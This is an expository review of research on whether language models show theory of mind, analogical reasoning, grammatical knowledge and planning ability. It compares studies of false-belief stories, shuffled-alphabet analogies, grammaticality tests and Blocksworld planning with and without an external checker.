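Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, which suggests that the word itself was not the problem. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognizes the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90%. A sentence of the same length about recognizing the label helped far less, so the improvement was not just due to adding text or mentioning another mental act. GPT-3.5 stayed close to chance even in the most helpful version, so it was probably missing other steps as well.

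Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match stories to familiar patterns, but that any theory of mind they have is less robust than a person's. The first conclusion is convincing for GPT-4, because the helpful version is no closer to the standard story than the version it failed on. But the helpful version states that Anna recognizes the ice cream, so the model only has to infer from her delight that she likes ice cream.

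Keller and Eisenmann read the same experiment as evidence that the errors come mostly from a poor model of the physical world, because a language model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. This explanation fits the table less well, since GPT-4 got only 20% even on the version that says anyone can see inside. It failed to get from what Anna could see to what she noticed and recognized. That step is an inference about her mind, and as Pi and colleagues say, such inferences are arguably a crucial part of theory of mind.

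### Asking for the character's perspective first

Researchers can also find out what a model is missing by keeping the story the same and changing how they prompt it. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this with SimToM, a method that uses two prompts. The first gives the model the story and asks which events a character knows about. The second gives the model only those events and asks the original question. If Jim leaves before Avi moves a ball, the second prompt doesn't mention the move, and the model only has to say where the ball is in the shortened story.

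The table shows accuracy on the false-belief questions in ToMI, a set of stories that a program generated from templates. Half of these questions are about what one character thinks another character thinks.

| Model | Plain question | Chain of thought | Two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 39.25% | 16.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.25% | 34% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 25.5% | 74.25% | 87.75% |

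GPT-4's score varied by 62 percentage points depending on the procedure. A tester who asked only the plain question would have concluded that GPT-4 can't do this, while one who used two prompts would have concluded that it usually can. Both results are correct for their conditions. A chain of thought nearly tripled GPT-4's score but halved GPT-3.5's, so it isn't a reliable remedy. Wilf and colleagues suggest that models that reason through the whole story tend to report what is actually true, because the story includes it.

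Putting both steps into a single prompt was much less effective for GPT-3.5. But when people, rather than the model, selected the events the character knew about, models scored almost perfectly. This suggests that most of the difficulty lies in working out what a character has missed. The model works this out itself in the first step of SimToM, so the method doesn't give it the answer. However, the tester has decided that the problem needs dividing and where to divide it, which a person following a conversation has to do unprompted.

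### How later models do

New models may pass the popcorn story because they were trained on it. Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for when a company keeps updating a model with the examples it failed on. The scores improve, but the model may work as it did before, much as adding answers to a multiplication lookup table improves it without changing how it works. Ullman had apologized in a footnote for publishing his stories, because future models could train on them.

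To avoid this, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote 14 new stories for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), two for each of seven of Ullman's changes. They tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and graded both the answers and the explanations. The models solved most of the stories. Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 when it could reason first, but averaged 70% on those ten without reasoning.

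In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and later reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, saying that the label overrides his memory. Asked why, it changed its answer to toys. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model could solve the problem but didn't reliably find the way to the solution. The question "Why?" may also have hinted that something was wrong.

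All the models did badly on two of the changes: transparent containers in the transfer story, and objects placed on containers instead of in them. GPT-5 got half marks on the first and none on the second, and the others got none on either. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu will look on the chest, although he would presumably see the flower when he came back.

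De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same models did well on stories about a single transparent container, where a reader also has to realize what the character can see. Perhaps the plot in which someone leaves and comes back is so familiar that it affects the models' answers more than the changed detail does. The experiment used two stories per change, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

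Older open models are less robust. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, wrote seven false-belief scenarios and up to ten altered versions of each, totaling 1,088 questions. All six models they tested, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, were much less accurate on the altered stories. Using a chain of thought raised accuracy overall but lowered it for some kinds of change.

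### The other half of the test: true beliefs

A model could pass every standard transfer story by always naming the place where the object started. To rule this out, a tester also needs stories in which the character sees the move and so has a true belief. A model using this shortcut would score 100% on the false-belief stories, 0% on the true-belief stories and 50% on average.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues' 2025 results for a reworded version of the ToMi stories. Effort is a setting that controls how much a reasoning model writes before answering.

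| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini attributed false beliefs more often, whether or not the character had one. A test of false beliefs alone would therefore show it improving from mediocre to almost perfect, but its average across true and false beliefs barely changed. This doesn't happen to every model, since o1 got better at true beliefs with more reasoning and stayed about as good at false ones.

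Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar pattern in 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each. The character either sees the object move or doesn't, and the last sentence says either that he "thinks" it is in a certain place or that he "goes to get" it from there. The versions also vary the order in which the two places are mentioned, so a model can't do well by always picking the last one. Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true.

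The effect of the word "thinks" is easiest to see in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched that data and found none of the stories in it. The columns give parameters in billions, and the scores are from the end of the first stage of training.

| Belief and wording | 1 | 7 | 13 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
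| False, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 56%, because it usually named the first place whether or not the character had seen the move. With "goes to get", the largest model got 83% on false beliefs and 75% on true ones. It couldn't have done that by always naming the same place, so it must have used information about what the character saw. People got 83% of the false-belief questions right in an earlier study with the same stories.

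Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the effect to how people use the word "thinks." A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex "knows" it, so "thinks" suggests that Alex may be wrong. To test this, they took the difference between a model's internal activity on the two wordings and added it to the model's activity as it read "goes to get" stories. As predicted, accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones. People show a similar but much weaker tendency.

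These tests compared the probabilities of two words, so even the models with reasoning training could not write a chain of thought. The results show models' immediate responses and may underestimate what reasoning models can do.

### What happens inside the model

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the answer. They studied two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on three tasks with the same structure:

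- Belief: Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and it then moves to Juniper Lane, with or without her seeing. Where would she go to find it?
- Photograph: A photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves. Where does the picture show it?
- Code: A short Python program makes either a copy of a list or a second name for the same list, and then changes the original. A copy keeps the old value, while a second name gives the new one.

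In each task, something represents the world, the world changes, and the representation is either updated or becomes outdated. The researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts and replaced one attention head's output on one prompt with its output on the other. If the answer changed, that head had helped determine it.

They found two largely separate groups of heads. One group, in the middle layers, detects whether the representation still matches the world. A later group retrieves the answer, and the signal from the middle layers influences whether it retrieves the old location or the current one. Mostly the same heads detect a mismatch in all three tasks. Across all the heads, effects on the belief task had a correlation of 0.90 with effects on the code task and 0.76 with effects on the photograph task.

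Sahin and colleagues then extracted the signal for "out of date" from one task and added it in another. On the belief questions, the signal from photographs shifted the model towards the alternative answer slightly more than the signal from beliefs did, and the signal from code had about three-quarters of the effect. Transfer was weaker in other directions. On the photograph questions, for example, the signal from code had only 23% of the effect of the signal from photographs.

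These results count against the idea that the models merely remember false-belief stories, because a Python program has no characters or cupboards. They also suggest that the answers don't depend entirely on a mechanism just for beliefs, although such a mechanism could exist alongside the general one. In people, a region where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs or maps, so people may process false beliefs partly in a different way from the models.

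A general mismatch detector could also explain some of the failures on reworded stories. If a character leaving the room is enough to trigger the detector, the model will give the object's old location unless it also accounts for the character being able to see the new one on returning. This is speculative, because Sahin and colleagues used only three simple story templates and no transparent containers.

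### Does rewording change the conditions or the task?

The word "rewording" covers two kinds of change. One changes the prompt, and therefore the test conditions, but leaves the right answer the same. Examples are replacing "transparent" with "see-through", replacing "thinks" with "goes to get", or adding an extra space. The other changes the task, because the model now has to answer a different question. Making the bag transparent, for instance, changes the right answer from chocolate to popcorn, and a reader has to use a different fact to reach it. Nearly all of Ullman's changes are of this second kind, as are true-belief stories.

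GPT-3.5 did well on the standard false-belief stories Kosinski used and badly on Ullman's variations of them. These early findings were compatible, and Ullman accepted the original results. Kosinski's title goes further than the findings, because "theory of mind" normally means the ability to work out what people believe in any simple situation. Ullman's results are strong evidence that GPT-3.5 couldn't do that reliably when it had to answer immediately.

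### Is robustness part of the ability?

Researchers still disagree about what counts as having theory of mind. Kouwenhoven and colleagues would attribute it to a model only if the model does equally well on true and false beliefs. De Haan and colleagues argue that earlier models already had most of the necessary skills, and that odd prompts disrupted them. Nickel and colleagues call a model's theory of mind robust if it scores above 50% on all ten kinds of altered story, a low threshold for questions with two possible answers.

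Theory of mind requires some robustness to changes in a story. A model that names an object's old location whether or not the character saw it moved isn't working out what the character believes, however well it scores on false-belief stories. But requiring success on every variation would be too strict, because people would fail too. A reasonable standard is whether models do about as well as people on the same mix of true-belief, false-belief and altered stories. GPT-3.5 clearly fell short of that standard. The 2025 reasoning models were much closer on most kinds of story, but some of them still attributed false beliefs to characters who had seen everything.

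Even a model that met this standard would not convince everyone. Kosinski argued that either models that pass the tests have a theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it in people either. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for children and still prove little about a machine, because we also judge minds by how they arrive at an answer. Hu and colleagues build on this by distinguishing between matching people's answers and matching the computation behind them, and think tests should aim at the computation. On that view, no score on reworded stories would be enough, and evidence about how models reach their answers, like that of Sahin and colleagues, matters more.

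## Were analogy and grammar tests measuring the model or the way it was asked?

A test score depends on the ability the test targets and on everything else needed to produce an answer. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. For example, a child who follows a story may fail a test about it because she misunderstands the question. Task demands were central to two published exchanges about language models, one on analogies between strings of letters and the other on whether sentences are grammatical.

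### Letter strings and shuffled alphabets

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed puzzles like this to study analogy, because the solver has to find a relation in one string and apply it to another.

The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students for *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. The puzzles used six kinds of change: adding the next letter, moving the last letter forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter out of sequence, and sorting the letters. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most kinds of problem. The psychologists concluded that it could reason by analogy on new problems without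 training for them.

Letter-string puzzles appear on many web pages, however, so GPT-3 may have seen similar ones in training. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, offers a way to check by changing a usual assumption of the task, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9, while keeping the reasoning the same. A model should do about as well on this "counterfactual" task as on the usual one if it has a general procedure, and worse if it depends on familiar material.

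In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) applied this idea to the letter strings. They shuffled the alphabet, gave the new order in the prompt, and used gaps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds of problem. It did about as well as before only on sorting and on removing a repeated letter, which don't require finding a letter missing from the string. The 121 students who took the same test still did well.

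Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three models and 263 people on many more alphabets. Some had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others were made of symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% of the simplest problems right, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models did worse on the altered ones. The gap was smaller on harder problems, because people struggled too. With three added complications, such as reversed order or distracting letters, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 19.5%.

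### Where the counting comes in

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also forces the solver to count. An earlier version of the reply, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) posted under the same title, includes a problem with this alphabet:

| Positions | Letters |
|---|---|
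| 1 to 9 | x y l k w b f z t |
| 10 to 18 | n j r q a h v g m |
| 19 to 26 | u o p d i c s e |

If q a h v becomes q a h m, what does k w b f become?

| Step | In this problem | Counting needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the first two strings | Only the last letter changes, from v to m | No |
| Find the relation between the two letters | v is 16th and m is 18th, so m is two places later | Yes |
| Carry the rule over to the new string | Replace f with the letter two places later | No |
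| Find the new letter | f is 7th and the 9th letter is t, so the answer is k w b t | Yes |

With the ordinary alphabet, the same problem would change a b c d to a b c f, and the answer for i j k l would be i j k n. A solver who knows the alphabet by heart hardly has to count.

### GPT-4 with and without code

To separate counting from analogy, Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions of letters without being told to. GPT-4 got 21.7% right when it had to give only the answer. A chain of thought helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still did clearly worse than people. With code, it did about as well as people. When told not to use code, the same version got 22.5% right, so the improvement came from using code.

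In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with code answered only 60 problems of each gap size, because the researchers had to grade its long answers by hand. It got 40 right with a gap of one letter and 30, or half, with a gap of two. Webb and colleagues' human participants, recruited online, got 51.5% right with a gap of two. Whether GPT-4 with code reached human level depends on which people it is compared with, because it would probably look weaker beside Hodel and West's students, who did well on the same kind of problem.

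Hodel and West themselves objected to using people as the standard. They pointed out that adults would beat children on these problems, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy.

### Does counting explain the failures?

Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether the models could use an altered alphabet by asking which letter comes just before or after a given one, and the models mostly answered correctly. The simplest analogies in their study also involve only neighboring letters, so the models failed many problems even though they could find the letter they needed.

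The counting explanation may still hold despite this result, because the check gives the model the relation to use, while in an analogy the model has to discover it. GPT-4 was very bad at discovering it. When Webb and colleagues showed it pairs of letters that were at most two places apart in their shuffled alphabet, it named the distance correctly only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing among those few distances.

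Webb and colleagues treat measuring the distance between letters as a side task that supplies the inputs to an analogy. That is reasonable for looking up the ninth letter, but less so for working out how v relates to m, because finding the relation is a large part of solving an analogy. GPT-4 with code got nine of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a string by a letter two places further on. In those nine, it treated the gap as one place and never ran code to measure it.

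Evidence from smaller models fits the counting explanation better. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used three-letter problems in the ordinary alphabet, such as b c d becoming a c d. After two solved examples, a Gemma model from Google got the changed first letter right 23.6% of the time. It got the unchanged third letter right every time, though copying a letter is easy. The model had apparently learned which letters to leave alone but couldn't reliably work out the new one.

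Counting can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results, which involved the "digit matrices" that Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented for their original study. Each matrix is a three-by-three grid with a pattern and a blank, such as 2 2 2, then 5 5 5, then 6 6 and a blank. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random position, or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
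|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, blank at the end | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81% |
| Symbols, blank at the end | 70.4% | 79% | 79.2% |
| Digits, blank in a random position | 77.1% | 48% | 47.7% |

The unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference to the models' performance, which is evidence against the idea that they merely recall similar problems. But moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 percentage points, even though it could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. When the blank comes last, the answer is just the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to predict. Unlike people, the models seem to have depended on that format.

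### Shuffled alphabets in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems, with 600 problems for each gap size.

| Model | Gap of one letter | Gap of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76% |
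| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The failure that Hodel and West found is therefore no longer typical of language models, though GLM-5.3 still scores well below the 51.5% that people scored. Long and colleagues describe the models' reasoning settings but don't mention a code tool. If the models didn't have one, the best of them can now do the counting in their written reasoning, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. The problems have been public for some time, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. Testing the models on a new alphabet would help rule that out. Webb and colleagues tried a new alphabet on GPT-4 with code, and its score hardly changed.

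Some of the lower scores may also understate the models' abilities. GPT-4 with code failed all 20 problems that involved correcting a sequence, but 16 of its answers followed a different rule that also fits the example. Sorting problems can be ambiguous in the same way. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the rule may be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. Long and colleagues accept only one answer per problem, and most of their models did worst on problems that involved correcting a sequence. Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of those problems when the gap was two.

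The two sides' claims about the letter strings are compatible. Webb and colleagues' own result of 21.7% confirms that GPT-4 did badly when it had to answer at once, and no critic had tested it with code. The two sides still disagree about whether finding the distance between two letters is part of the analogy, and whether an answer that relies on code is the model's own. The original claim that GPT-3 had a very general ability was too strong, because a general ability should still work with a new alphabet or a blank in a different place. But GPT-4's success with code on a new alphabet shows that its analogies were more than copies of old puzzles.

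### Which demands belong to the test?

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe a task demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, but turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand, because the test-taker also has to understand a story.

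Researchers tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability. For the digit matrices, the more demanding method required the model to write the missing digits, while the less demanding one compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed list of answers. Models generally did better with the less demanding method, especially smaller models. This pattern was statistically clear for digit matrices, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The researchers also followed one model through its training, and it could solve digit matrices earlier when tested with the fixed list than when it had to write the digits.

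A failure by a small model is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than the same failure by a large one. But a test that lists possible answers supplies the right one, and someone who recognizes a solution may be unable to produce it. Hu and Frank acknowledge that the choice of options can also distort the results. Testers have to define the ability before they can call a requirement a task demand, and the dispute over counting was about that definition.

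### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times. One of the models, davinci3, is the version of GPT-3 used in the analogy studies.

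| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59% | 60% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 75% |

A perfect judge would say "yes" half the time. The figures for davinci3 imply that it said "yes" to about 95% of the grammatical sentences and more than 80% of the ungrammatical ones. The models were also inconsistent. On average, nearly two of the ten answers about a sentence differed from the model's usual answer. The 80 people who took the test were much better at spotting ungrammatical sentences, and more consistent. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had learned neither the relevant rules of grammar nor the meaning of words.

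A researcher can also measure what a model expects without asking it anything. Hu and Frank give this pair of sentences as an example:

- Rachelle had bought that chair.
- Rachelle had bought that chairs.

Asking the model about the second sentence tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means and can express its knowledge as a "yes" or "no". The other method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The sentences are identical up to the last word, so only the probability of that word differs. Suppose a model gives "chair" a probability of 1 in 50 and "chairs" 1 in 5,000. The grammatical sentence is then 100 times more probable, so the model passes regardless of how it would have answered a question.

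In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a matching partner for each of the 80 sentences and compared probabilities in this way. The models were right on all or nearly all the pairs for seven of the eight kinds of grammatical rule. The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, on which people had got only 47.1% right. The less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

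Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted sentences of that type. A model that accepts them may reflect real variation among speakers.

People had also been limited to two keys, one for "correct" and one for "not correct", while the models could answer freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the full instructions that people had seen, including the two letters to choose from, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. The two older models, davinci2 and davinci3, still scored close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

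### The original authors' reply

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that comparing two sentences is a different task from judging one. People had seen each sentence on its own, and whether a sentence breaks a rule doesn't depend on how it compares with another. They argued that if probabilities reveal grammaticality, a single probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In Hu and colleagues' data, the best possible cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same accuracy as the original questions had produced.

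This result is weaker evidence about the models' grammar than it seems, because the probability of a whole sentence also depends on its length and on how rare its words are. One of the grammatical test sentences has 26 words and involves an ancient manuscript, a grad student and a card catalog. Any reasonable model will assign it a far lower probability than the ungrammatical "Rachelle had bought that chairs", so no cut-off can classify both correctly. Comparing matched sentences removes these differences, but it also supplies a corrected version, which a person doesn't need in order to reject a sentence. Leivada and colleagues are right that success on pairs doesn't show that a model can reject a sentence without one.

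They also found a questionable grading decision. When one model responded "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu and colleagues counted the final "C" as the answer "correct". Their reply gives only this example, so it doesn't show how much such answers affected the scores. Regrading the models' responses would show this.

Dentella and colleagues had anticipated the objection that their models misunderstood the question. They answered that if critics can always blame the test, nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language. This is a fair warning against choosing a method after seeing the results, but comparing the probabilities of matched sentences was already standard practice, and the two-letter prompt came from their own experiment with people.

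The main claims in this exchange are compatible too. Davinci3 did poorly when asked whether sentences were grammatical, but it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in most pairs. The dispute is over which of these results counts as knowing grammar. A speaker's implicit preferences probably matter more for a theory of how people acquire language, because children form correct sentences long before they can discuss them. The model's answers to questions matter more to someone who wants it to proofread an essay.

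The near-chance scores came from models released in 2022 and early 2023, and GPT-4 already did much better with the two-letter prompt, so those scores are no guide to the models of 2025 and 2026. Testing with matched sentences also has its own pitfalls. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether models understand what grammatical constructions mean, and includes sentences in which two names are swapped. Mid-sized models often scored very differently on different versions of the same construction, which suggests that they relied on superficial cues. The effect was smaller in larger models.

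### Nested sentences, with and without practice

A related comparison used sentences such as "The dogs that the girl feeds are asleep", in which one clause sits inside another. The verb "feeds" has to agree with "girl", not "dogs". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021) found that four transformer models were almost perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together, but fell below chance when three more words separated them, as in "the girl beside the gates feeds".

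*Language Models as Models of Language* reports a reanalysis by Andrew Lampinen, who pointed out that the people in the "unlike humans" comparison had received training and feedback on the task, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen put some examples in the prompt, DeepMind's Chinchilla model did as well as people. In Dentella and colleagues' test, which included no such training, people scored 47.1% on nested sentences. This also suggests that practice matters, although those sentences were different.

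The original finding still holds for the four models when they are prompted without examples, but it doesn't show that people handle nested sentences better under equal conditions. The analogy studies had a milder form of the same mismatch. Webb and colleagues, Hodel and West, and Lewis and Mitchell all gave an example problem to their human participants but not to the models.

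## Can language models plan without an external checker?

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of simple planning problems in one test by itself. It then solved most of a sample of the problems it had failed when a program checked each attempt and reported the mistakes. Researchers at Arizona State University, led by Subbarao Kambhampati, concluded that language models can't plan but can be useful in a system that includes a checker. Since then, reasoning models have solved much harder problems without a checker.

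### A problem with three blocks

Blocksworld is a standard problem in research on automated planning. A hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the hand can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
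| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and Y is clear |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and Y is clear | X is on Y and clear, Y is no longer clear, and the hand is empty |

Suppose the yellow block is on the red block, the blue block is next to them on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have red on blue and blue on yellow. This plan works:

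1. Unstack yellow from red.
2. Put down yellow.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on yellow.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on blue.

The order matters. After putting yellow down, the hand could stack red on blue straight away, which achieves half of the goal. But blue would no longer be clear, so the hand would have to take red off again before moving blue. Planning researchers call this an interaction between subgoals, and it is the main reason planning is harder than listing sensible actions.

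Classical planners are programs that search for a plan. They read problems in a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and treat all names as arbitrary labels. Researchers can therefore disguise a problem by changing the names without making it harder for a planner. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings. This renaming changes only the test conditions, because the prompt still defines every action and the correct plan is the same apart from the names.

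### What a checker can do

VAL is a program that goes through a plan one action at a time, checks the preconditions, and confirms that the goal holds at the end. Researchers have used checkers like VAL in three ways:

| Use | What happens | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | The checker marks the final plan after the model has finished | Nothing |
| Stopping | Software repeats the same question until the checker accepts an answer | Nothing, but it gets more attempts |
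| Feedback | The checker's verdict or error report goes into the next prompt | That its plan was wrong, and perhaps why |

A model plans "without an external checker" if no checker affects which plan it ends up with. Nearly all the experiments below use a checker for grading, but a checker that only grades the finished plan doesn't help the model produce it.

### GPT-4 on Blocksworld

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The problems are part of PlanBench, a benchmark the Arizona State group started in 2022. The prompt described the actions in English, and VAL graded one plan per problem. The table shows how many problems GPT-4 solved.

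| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One example with a chain of thought | 214 | 54 | not reported |

Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems and 4.3% of those with misleading names. Of 50 people who each tried one ordinary problem, 39 solved it. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching patterns, because changing the names should not affect reasoning.

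The misleading names may also have been confusing in themselves, but this is a weak defense of GPT-4. People would presumably do worse on the renamed problems too, though the study gives no figures for them. In a later test by the same group, the prompt included a translation back into the ordinary names, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the renamed problems. It could have solved about a third of them by translating each one first.

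Valmeekam and colleagues then gave GPT-4 another try at 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems it had failed, sending it VAL's error reports for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of them, after an average of 3.7 rounds. It also solved 35 of 50 failed problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, but only 5 of 50 on renamed Blocksworld.

### Why 34% and 82% are not comparable

GPT-4 solved 34% of all 600 problems without feedback. With feedback, it solved 82% of a sample of 50 drawn from the 394 problems it had got wrong. Its score on those 50 therefore rose from zero to 82%, not from 34%.

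If the 50 problems were typical of the failures, GPT-4 with VAL would have solved about 82% of the 394 failed problems, or about 323. Adding the original 206 gives 529 of 600, or 88%. A separate experiment supports this estimate. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 randomly generated problems alone and 88 with feedback from VAL.

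The same calculation for the problems with misleading names gives about 14%, compared with 4.3% without feedback. GPT-4 rarely proposed a nearly correct plan for these problems, so there were few plans that the checker's feedback could help fix.

The group later wrote that performance in Blocksworld "improves to 82%", without mentioning that the model had already failed all 50 problems. Readers who compare this figure with 34% will underestimate how much the checker helped, so the omission weakens the group's case for using one.

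### "LLMs can't plan"

*Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) claims that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. It describes the models as large, unreliable memories that are good at suggesting ideas. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati says that the models do "approximate retrieval", reconstructing a likely answer word by word from patterns in their training data.

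Part of the case is empirical. By 2024 the group had repeated its tests on newer models, with similar results. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of the 600 ordinary problems when given no example, but none of the renamed ones.

The group also makes a theoretical argument that a model takes the same time to produce the next token whether the question is easy or hard, while real reasoning should take longer on a hard question. The obvious objection is that a model can take more time by writing a chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues answer in a footnote that asking for written steps, or training a model on them, changes the original prompt or training. The argument therefore applies only to models that have to answer at once, although the paper's title doesn't include that limit.

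They explain claims to the contrary by distinguishing knowledge about planning from the ability to produce a plan that can be carried out. A model can list what a wedding needs, and the list looks like a plan because nobody checks whether the steps interfere with each other. The distinction is useful because, as the three-block problem shows, a tempting order of actions can fail even when every action in it is sensible.

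Kambhampati also doubts that success after training on planning problems would show that a model can plan. In the 2023 study, GPT-3 solved 6 of 600 problems before training on a separate set of 1,000, and 122 afterward. In his view, such training turns planning into recall, much as an interview question stops testing reasoning once candidates have practiced it. This worry is reasonable for familiar problems, but it makes the claim that models can't plan on their own hard to refute, because a critic can attribute any success to training. The renamed problems are valuable because Kambhampati himself accepts them as a test.

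### The loop they recommend

The group's alternative is called LLM-Modulo. It is a loop in which a model generates plans and other programs test and criticize them:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Critics check the plan. "Hard" critics such as VAL check whether it is correct, and "soft" critics judge matters such as style.
3. If a hard critic objects, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt.
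4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until all the hard critics accept one or the attempts run out.

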